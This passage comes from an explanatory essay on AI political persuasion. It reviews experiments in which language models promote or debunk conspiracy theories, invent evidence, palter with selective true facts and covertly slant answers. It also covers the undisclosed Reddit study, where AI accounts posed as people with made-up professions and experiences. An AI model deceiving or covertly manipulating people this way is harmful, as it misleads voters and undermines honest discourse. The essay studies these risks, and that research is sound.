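These definitions are hardest to apply when an AI makes many claims quickly. In a typical 14-minute conversation, the unrestricted AI made 37 claims, or about one every 23 seconds. A voter who spent two minutes looking up each one would need more than an hour. She can see every claim, so nothing is hidden in the obvious sense. But she can't evaluate them all, and on Susser and colleagues' account, the chance to evaluate reasons is what makes persuasion rational.

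She could check a sample instead. If one claim in five were false, checking five at random would find at least one false claim about two times in three, since the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The checks would take ten minutes and might give her reason not to trust the rest, but they wouldn't show what the model had left out.

Most people probably won't do even this. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants could therefore sincerely say that facts had persuaded them while being mistaken about which claims were true.

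Accepting claims without checking them can be rational, because people could learn little from doctors, teachers or newspapers otherwise. It becomes risky when the speaker is arguing for one side and has no reputation to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections than the humans' shorter ones. But opinions that people form with little thought usually fade sooner, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'.

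Whether the flood is manipulation depends largely on why it works. If a voter eventually meets the argument that matters to her, the model is doing roughly what a good library does, only faster. But a long list can also persuade because it looks impressive. A campaigner who pads the list for that reason is exploiting a mental shortcut, and under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition the result is manipulative if it damages the voter's judgement. The conversations in these two cases might be identical word for word, so a regulator who read the transcript could check the claims but couldn't tell why they had persuaded the voter.

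Soros's objection to Popper can hold even if flooding a voter with claims isn't manipulation. He assumed that campaigners had to get round people's reasoning to mislead them, but a persuader who supplies nearly all the facts in a conversation can mislead a voter who reasons well. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiments argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them. If a model can produce equally convincing claims for either side, what a voter believes after talking to it depends on who set up the chatbot, however carefully she thinks about what it tells her.

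## Does the truth have an advantage when a model argues?

Soros's claim that respect for the facts is a handicap combines two questions that experiments can separate. The first is whether a true conclusion is easier to argue for than a false one. This difference is called the truth advantage, and open debate will improve policy only if it exists. The second is whether sticking to accurate claims makes a persuader less effective. The answers may differ, since a campaigner can defend a true conclusion with invented figures or a false one with correct facts.

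Early results seemed to favor the truth. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with GPT-4 substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction persisted two months later. But the AI argued only against the theories, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for them.

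### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in too many other ways to compare fairly. A computer then randomly assigned each participant an AI that argued the theory was true or one that argued it was false. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so an AI that promoted a theory was usually promoting a falsehood.

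The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost none of its safeguards, and the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. Average belief started at 55. After a conversation of about five minutes, it rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

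The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The model promoted the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

Large changes of belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Someone who falls from 55 to 15 has more or less given up the theory, while someone who rises from 55 to 68 has only become more suspicious. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment.

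Participants preferred the AI that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8), said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after talking to it. They rated the two versions about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the promoting AI agreed with them while the debunking AI had to contradict them. A campaigner could apparently mislead people this way without losing their goodwill.

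Political views made no clear difference to how far people's opinions moved. Opinions moved further in both directions among people who trusted AI, and less among those who used it often.

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read that the AI might have lied to them, and a second AI, which had the full transcript, rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this correction reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began with 49% confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after they talked to GPT-4o and fell to 10% after the correction.

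This is encouraging, but few voters will get such a thorough correction. Participants were corrected within minutes, by a source that knew exactly what they had heard and admitted that they had been deceived. Americans who believed that Saddam Hussein was behind the September 11 attacks received no comparable correction.

### The truth constraint

A truth constraint is an instruction or training that makes a model argue only with accurate claims. In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

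| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The constraint cut the effect of promoting a theory by nearly two-thirds. The effect of debunking barely changed, and the small drop could be due to chance.

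It worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't. It often began to set out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it had 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory. But if all the conversations had been like the other 85%, belief would have risen by about 7.8 points, so weaker arguments seem to account for slightly more than half of the drop in the average rise in belief from 11.9 to 4.6 points.

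The comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment. The researchers recruited the third group separately, its members were about 11 years younger on average, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis. Still, differences between the groups could account for the result only if they weakened promotion without affecting debunking, and that pattern is hard to explain without the constraint.

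### Misleading people with true claims

Even with the constraint, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were almost all false. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, helps explain how. An AI could argue that NASA faked the Moon landings by truthfully saying that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, and that the flag seems to ripple in the film. It would leave out the rod that held the flag up and the hundreds of kilograms of Moon rock that scientists have studied since.

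A conclusion depends on all the evidence, and a persuader can choose which part of it to show. Suppose there are 40 independent facts about a theory, 10 for it and 30 against, and each fact multiplies or divides the odds by 1.25. A voter who starts at 50% and hears only the 10 favourable facts should be about 90% confident (1.25¹⁰ gives odds of about 9 to 1). If she heard all 40, she should be about 1% confident. She can reason perfectly from true facts and still be badly wrong if she takes them for a fair sample. Knowing that the speaker chose them should make her more cautious, but she can't tell how cautious to be without knowing what is missing.

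Most of what GPT-4o said when promoting conspiracy theories was accurate even without the constraint. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand likewise says of election chatbots that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

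Fact-checkers can do little about paltering, because they have no false statement to flag. An opponent who supplies the missing facts can do more to counter it, but a voter alone with a chatbot doesn't hear from an opponent.

### Four models and a social media post

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave each of 1,272 people one of four leading models of the time. All four models had the same instructions, which again allowed them to invent evidence.

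| Model | Promoted the theory when told to | False claims when told to promote | Change in belief when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and it refused outright in another 16% of conversations. Its training evidently worked like a truth constraint. The other three models promoted the theories readily. Gemini was better at debunking them (25.3 points), while Claude (17.1) and Grok (18.5) were slightly better at promoting them.

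Among the three models that complied, the one that lied least had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini complied less often, which lowered its average. But there is no sign here that a model has to lie more to be more persuasive.

Participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The truth had a clear advantage in these posts. After the debunking conversations, the share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2. After the promoting conversations, the share who would support it rose by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, a borderline result that could be chance, and did not reliably change with Gemini. When the models followed the researchers' instructions,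 debunking had roughly three times as much effect as promotion on what people would post.

People's private beliefs had moved about equally in both directions, so belief can't explain the gap. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. If people behave the same way with real posts, the falsehoods an AI convinces them of will spread less than its corrections. But the ballot is secret, so people can still base their vote on a theory they would be embarrassed to post.

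### When do listeners notice a falsehood?

The conspiracy experiments used people who were unsure, who may be the least able to recognise a false argument. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with American psychology students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, all with known answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

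When the students had been unsure, arguing for the right answer gave the model no advantage. In the first experiment, it changed 76% of their answers when it argued for the right one and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be chance. When they had been confident, the model did much better arguing for the right answer. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, before it had any track record, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues think people who know little about a question have nothing to check the argument against.

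Even so, confidence gave students limited protection. In a later experiment, the researchers picked the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The model still talked 42% of the students out of the right answer. A one-line message giving the wrong answer, with no argument, succeeded 17% of the time.

Feedback mattered more. After each conversation, the researchers told some students which answer was correct. On the last question, a model that had been right all four times before persuaded 67% of these students to give up their correct answer, while one that had been wrong every time persuaded 21%. Among students who received no feedback, the figures were 38% for the model that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong, which are not reliably different.

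Politics is often closer to the version without feedback. A voter may learn within months whether a new bus route is any good, but she may never learn whether a tax cut caused the growth that followed it. Popper relied on voters to learn from experience whom to trust, and this evidence suggests that they can when the answer comes quickly and clearly.

Quiz results can exaggerate the truth advantage. In a quiz experiment by Schoenegger and his colleagues, people chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. But many would have chosen the right answer without help. If 70% would have, for example, Claude's arguments added 18.6 percentage points for right answers and 15.7 for wrong ones, which is much closer to a tie. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* also reports that Claude's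 lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5). However, the humans had already reached 85% with right answers, which left little room to beat them.

Listeners are no better at noticing false claims in political conversations. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between a persuader's inaccuracy and listeners' suspicion of lying, which means that inaccuracy explains about a quarter of 1% of the variation in suspicion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

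The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments did better once they had feedback, and could tell roughly how often the model had been wrong. But they couldn't tell why, and thought it about as likely that the model had made honest mistakes as that someone had told it to mislead them. Soros wants voters to punish deliberate deception, which requires them to distinguish it from honest mistakes.

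### Do false claims persuade better?

If listeners rarely notice false claims, a campaigner might expect to gain by using more of them. The *Science* experiments on what makes a model persuasive seem to support this. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

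| Change | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|
| Telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence | 62%, compared with 78% for other instructions |
| Telling GPT-4.5 to use facts and evidence (second experiment) | 56%, compared with 70% |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 12.5 percentage points lower |
| A scorer that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.2 percentage points lower |

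Combining the most persuasive settings would produce an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate but no more persuasive.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes this as a trade-off: the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the arguments persuade. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made 25 or more claims per conversation. At the accuracy rates in the table, these would include roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 and 2 under other instructions, so listeners would have heard about twice as many true claims as well as more false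 ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the by-product explanation by telling a large Llama model to make up information. The model became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points. But across all their conditions, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. Inventing facts seems to help a persuader mainly when there aren't enough real ones.

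The election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland support the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to the facts, and most of the claims were accurate. But according to Vargiu and Nai, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model. They think the models have more information about some positions than others, so the same instruction to be truthful produces uneven results. The training text may also contain more false claims in support of right-leaning candidates. Or the fact-checking could be biased, though the same bias would have to appear in three countries with different parties and issues.

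The inaccuracy did not obviously help or hurt the less accurate side, since neither side's chatbot clearly gained more votes in the American or Canadian experiment. But the candidates differed in many other ways, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of honesty.

### Conspiracy theories about recent events

An honest persuader should have the most trouble when few facts are available. This often happens after a shocking event, when rumours spread before investigators have learned much. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI debunking within days of two such events: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

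The participants were 472 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 who held them about the second. Some talked to a Google Gemini model that tried to change their minds, and others read a list of 15 checked facts. A control group debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the control group, the conversations about Trump reduced conspiratorial belief by 7.0 points and those about Kirk by 7.5. They reduced it by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did.

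The AI adapted to how much was known at the time. When almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on facts and reasoning than it did in conversations about older theories. It more often urged people to be cautious, asked what evidence would change their minds, and recommended credible sources. After Kirk's death, when more information was available, it argued much as it did about older theories. Costello and colleagues also suggest that new beliefs may be easier to change because the people who hold them also have little evidence so far.

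Some evidence suggested a longer effect. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. Participants who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying the truth about this second event would stay hidden from most people. But the conversations about Kirk had no such effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church soon afterwards.

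The debunking AI was also sometimes wrong. In 34 conversations about Kirk, it gave the false answer that nobody had murdered him, perhaps because its training data ended before his death. People who rely on a model during a crisis may be using one whose training data contains nothing about that crisis.

Neither experiment tested an AI that promoted the new theories. A liar might have a larger advantage in the first days after an event than on older subjects, because he can invent evidence that an honest persuader has to wait for. The success of debunking therefore shows that an honest AI can still persuade people when facts are scarce, but it doesn't show that an honest AI would beat a dishonest one.

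### When is honesty a handicap?

In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o reduced belief in false theories by 11.0 points when constrained to tell the truth. The standard version, which was free to invent evidence, raised belief by about as much when it argued for the theories. The honest side therefore roughly tied, whereas Soros pictured an honest politician losing to a liar. The constraint seriously handicapped the model only when it argued for a false conclusion.

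A tie still counts against the view that open debate leads to better policies. If two equally good models argue for opposite sides and both may invent evidence, their effects will roughly cancel out, and the voter will end up about where she began, whether the claim is true or false. If both have to be accurate, the true side should come out about 6 points ahead (11.0 − 4.6), assuming the two effects simply offset each other. The debate would then favor the truth because of a rule about what the models may say, not because listeners see through falsehoods. This fits Soros's call for new ground rules better than it fits his claim that honesty loses.

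Without such a rule, the truth has an advantage when listeners already know something about the subject or soon find out who was right. A nurse is much harder to mislead about staffing on her own ward than about a foreign dictator's weapons, and if she is misled about the weapons, it may be years before anyone can show her that she was wrong.

Honesty in these experiments also meant only that the model's claims were accurate. The constrained model still argued for one side and didn't have to volunteer the best evidence against its own case. If voters want easy answers, as Soros complained, a candidate who admits that her plan will raise taxes and may not work could well lose votes to one who says nothing false but doesn't mention the cost. The experiments didn't test this kind of candor, which may still be a handicap.

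## How much of the effect survives outside experiments?

Outside an experiment, a campaign has to find voters who are willing to talk, and the effect has to last until they vote. Both requirements greatly reduce the effect.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Most people use chatbots for things like spreadsheets or holiday plans, and politics comes up now and then. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot can persuade people under those conditions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic arose naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation openly meant to persuade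 them.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. On a 0–100 scale, they would be roughly 1 and 9 points if answers have a standard deviation of 25.

In the open conversation, a chatbot that set out to persuade the same kind of people moved them about as far as chatbots do in other experiments. This makes the small covert effect more informative, because it is less likely that the participants were unusually stubborn or the policy unusually hard to argue about.

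The covert effect could be small for two reasons. Perhaps the policy seldom came up, so the chatbot had few chances to argue. If a covert argument were as powerful as the open conversation, just over 9% of people would need to have met one to produce the average of 0.034 (0.034 / 0.36). Or perhaps most people met the argument but it had little effect, because a few remarks in an answer about something else carry far fewer facts than a whole conversation. The first explanation is less reassuring, since a chatbot could bring up the topic itself, or people might ask about it more often during an election campaign. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the second. In that study, models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but their ordinary informational answers had no detectable effect.

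Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is a fair reading of their result, but the experiment covered one policy for eight weeks. Someone who controlled a chatbot could slant its answers on taxes, immigration and crime at once, and several small shifts towards the same party might add up. People may also use the same chatbot for years and come to trust it, and later models may argue better. We can't tell from the experiment how much any of this would matter.

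### How quickly does the effect fade?

In the *Science* experiments on what makes a model persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after people had talked to GPT-4o. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, followed people for five weeks after they had talked to a Claude model or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The model and the teacher both argued for lower college fees for illegal immigrants.

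The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again, and 2,782 answered.

| Persuader | Time since | Effect at once | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 0.36 points out of 5 | 0.21 | 57% |
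| Video of a teacher (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 0.35 points out of 5 | 0.20 | 56% |
| AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 7.3 points out of 100 | 0.4, which could be chance | 5% |

Persuasion by AI seems to fade about as fast as persuasion by people, or slightly more slowly. The estimate of the AI's remaining effect ranges from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the effect is probably real but may be tiny. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, though people who had talked to AI were as likely to return for it as those who had talked to a human.

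The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If 40% of it survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months (0.4¹⁰), but 14% of the AI's effect remained. The 40% and 14% figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a shift disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

Fading matters less if the persuader can get people to act at once. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a new £1 bonus and found that the earlier persuasion had no detectable effect on how much of it they donated. But Save the Children still had the money from the first round, and the signatures from the petition experiments remain even if the signers lose their enthusiasm. A campaign might similarly try to reach voters while they have a postal ballot in front of them.

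An AI might also talk to a voter more than once. Suppose they have one conversation a month, each shifts her opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the total shift remains by the next conversation. The total just after each conversation would rise from 10 points to 14, then to 15.6, and would level off near 17 (10 / 0.6). This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

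### Why does exposure matter so much?

The average shift in an electorate depends on exposure, meaning how many people receive a persuasive message and how often. For a single conversation, it is the share of voters who have the conversation multiplied by the effect on each of them. If 5% of voters have one conversation with an effect of 13 points, average attitude moves by 0.65 points (0.05 × 13). Months later, when the effect on each of them has fallen to 1.9 points, the average is only about 0.1 points from where it started. A much weaker message that moved every voter by 1 point would initially shift the average more than the conversation did.

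Making the model more persuasive would help only modestly. Increasing its effect from 13 points to 20 would raise the immediate average from 0.65 to 1 point, while getting four times as many people to talk to the original model would raise it to 2.6. A campaign that reaches 1% of voters could in principle reach 50 times as many, but a 13-point effect can't grow 50-fold on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that reaches a similar conclusion about digital content in general, where exposure varies far more than persuasiveness.

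The same arithmetic makes the covert chatbot look less harmless. On the yes-or-no question, an open conversation that moves participants by 21 percentage points moves the electorate by about 1 point if one voter in 20 has it. A covert chatbot that moves its users by 1 point has the same effect if every voter uses it. No single chatbot reaches every voter, but a covert one doesn't have to persuade people to start a political conversation, which is the hardest part for a campaign.

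### What does a persuaded voter cost?

Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with ordinary video advertisements. "Persuaded" here means that the voter came to support a policy, though they might still vote as before.

For the advertisements, Chen and colleagues started from the effect that remained after about a month in their experiment, roughly 5 percentage points. Viewers at home pay less attention than participants told to watch carefully, so the team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%, which leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one person in 2,000. Campaign professionals said that 1,000 viewings cost about $50 in 2024, so the 2,000 viewings needed to persuade one person would cost about $100.

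For the chatbots, they paid for real conversations in three ways and assumed that each one had the full 5-point effect.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage depends on treating the two methods differently. If advertisements kept 14% of their effect outside experiments, as the median expert expected, persuading a voter would cost about $7. If chatbots also kept only 14%, it would cost roughly $340 to $530. Google's price for the advertisements was also much lower, at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 viewings. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this and chose figures that favoured the chatbot to avoid underestimating the risk.

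The chatbot should lose less of its effect than the advertisement, since someone who types replies must be paying some attention. But it would probably still lose some of it. When the researchers compared transcripts, people recruited through Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. These estimates may be too high, because a university ran the advertisements, and people tend to respond more to universities than to other organisations. Prolific was cheaper but had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade about 5,500 voters. A month of YouTube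 advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them on the 1% assumption, or 294,000 on the 14% assumption.

In 2025 the chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive, but in the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, which used better models, chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a video on the same college fees policy. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the chatbot's cost would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49, though a more persuasive model doesn't make people more willing to start talking to it.

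### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, was one of the candidates who used AI texting before the November 2026 midterms. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard. Campaigns give a model material they have approved and tell it how to engage people. The model can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. Some campaigns also use it to try to change voters' minds.

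*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied moved by 13 points, the average among all targeted voters would move by only 0.22 points. If only those who stayed for an hour moved that much, the average would move by at most about 0.04 points. An hour of texting may also contain just a few messages, because people put their phones down between replies.

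This reply rate is close to the 0.9% that Chen and colleagues got with their paid invitation. The example in which 5% of voters have a full conversation therefore overstates how many people a persuader would reach, at least for campaigns that contact people without warning.

Unwanted contact may also annoy people. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue, through either a human or an AI chatbot. People reacted less favorably when the campaign was trying to persuade them, and also when it used AI. Their reactions to a real message may differ, but a campaign that texts 100,000 people to reach 1,700 could irritate many of the others.

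Tadepalli also cites evidence from advertising and polls. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and then lost badly. He argues that if AI messages had been changing minds, Republicans should have gained from a late swing that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

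This is weak evidence about persuasive chatbots. An AI-generated advertisement can't hold a conversation, so the experiments give little reason to expect it to have much effect. The Republicans' loss doesn't show that the spending had no effect either, since they might have lost by more without it. And an effect of half a point is too small to detect with polls when they are wrong by four points for other reasons.

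A campaign could get better evidence from a field experiment, as Kalla and Broockman did with canvassing. AI texting would suit such an experiment well, because software can easily text only a random half of the list.

### Influence operations

The foreign influence operations that companies have exposed mostly failed to find an audience, even though governments that want to deceive voters have fewer scruples than a congressional candidate. Tadepalli points to the reports that OpenAI has published since 2024 on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

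He also mentions that the Midas Project exposed hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but this is only his impression. Fake accounts may also have other uses, such as making a minority opinion look popular or making politicians think voters care about an issue.

OpenAI can report only the operations it finds, and a clumsy operation is probably easier to find than a skilful one. The early operations mostly posted messages instead of holding long conversations, the method that works best in experiments. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, covert influence operations now reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations as well, so the early failures may be a poor guide to what current operations can do.

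### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich showed that AI persuaders can operate in a public forum for months without its moderators knowing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts didn't disclose that they were AI. The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March, when the researchers told them that it had ended. They told the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts.

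Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. Some versions of the system guessed a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts and tailored the reply to them. For each post, models drafted 16 replies, another model chose the best in a tournament, and the software posted the winner after a random delay. The experimenters had told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

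Many of the comments misled readers about who wrote them. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or membership of a group, in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. In one comment opposing restrictions on the vote, it claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who understood society better than most political analysts. A false statement about the writer is harder to check than one about the minimum wage, and it may earn trust that facts alone would not.

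The AI also cited outside sources, such as laws or research, in three-quarters of its comments. It did so more often than people on the forum, who relied more on experience. This resembles the fact-heavy style that worked best in the persuasion experiments. Jaidka and Ahmed also found cues that may encourage mental shortcuts, such as vivid examples in 44% of the comments. But they counted what the comments contained and didn't test which features changed anyone's mind. Their category for targeting a reader's identity is also broad enough to include a comment that only mentioned teenagers.

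Users of r/ChangeMyView can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and according to public reports, the AI accounts received between 6 and 12 each. Some people evidently found the comments convincing. However, a delta records only what someone says just after reading an argument. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have also asked for arguments against their opinions, which makes them more like volunteers in a survey experiment than like a voter who gets an unexpected text. The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can go unnoticed than that they can change public opinion.

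### What can the absence of visible effects tell us?

The sceptics accept that AI persuades people in experiments but doubt it will have much influence elsewhere. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. He expects these obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether it is used to spread lies or to help people give up smoking.

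Karthik Tadepalli also worries that people who volunteer for these conversations are unusually easy to persuade. He adds that they trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser has to say something interesting before people close the door.

Their strongest evidence is the direct measurements: the 1.7% reply rate, the 0.9% who accepted a paid invitation, the small effect of eight weeks of covert argument, and the effect that mostly faded within months. These figures don't depend on detecting AI's influence in election results. They count strongly against the fear that a campaign could buy a persuasive model and persuade a country in a few weeks.

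The argument that nobody has seen AI sway an election is much weaker. A lack of visible effects is informative only if an effect would have been visible. If AI had moved the midterm vote by ten points, pollsters and campaigns would surely have noticed, but they could not have told a half-point shift apart from polling error or the effects of the candidates' merits and the economy. There was no identical election without chatbots to compare it with. Secret persuaders also try to avoid detection, and the moderators on Reddit found out only because the researchers told them.

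This reply is limited, because an effect being hard to measure is no reason to think it exists. The reply allows for small effects in the midterms but doesn't support any particular estimate of them. Small effects can decide close elections, but so can ordinary campaigning, bad weather and a candidate's careless remark.

The shortage of attention seems to limit AI persuasion more reliably than some other proposed limits, such as people learning to dismiss arguments they recognise as coming from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, and in Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Identity checks on websites may be more effective, since they could help keep bots away from voters.

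The scarcity of attention that Simon described mainly limits outsiders who have to interrupt people. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that runs one could try to influence them without buying an advertisement or sending a text. The eight-week experiment suggests that the company would gain little on any one policy. But a shift of 1 percentage point among a large share of voters could decide a close referendum, and polls would be too imprecise to detect it.

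## When does persuasion lead a majority to the wrong answer?

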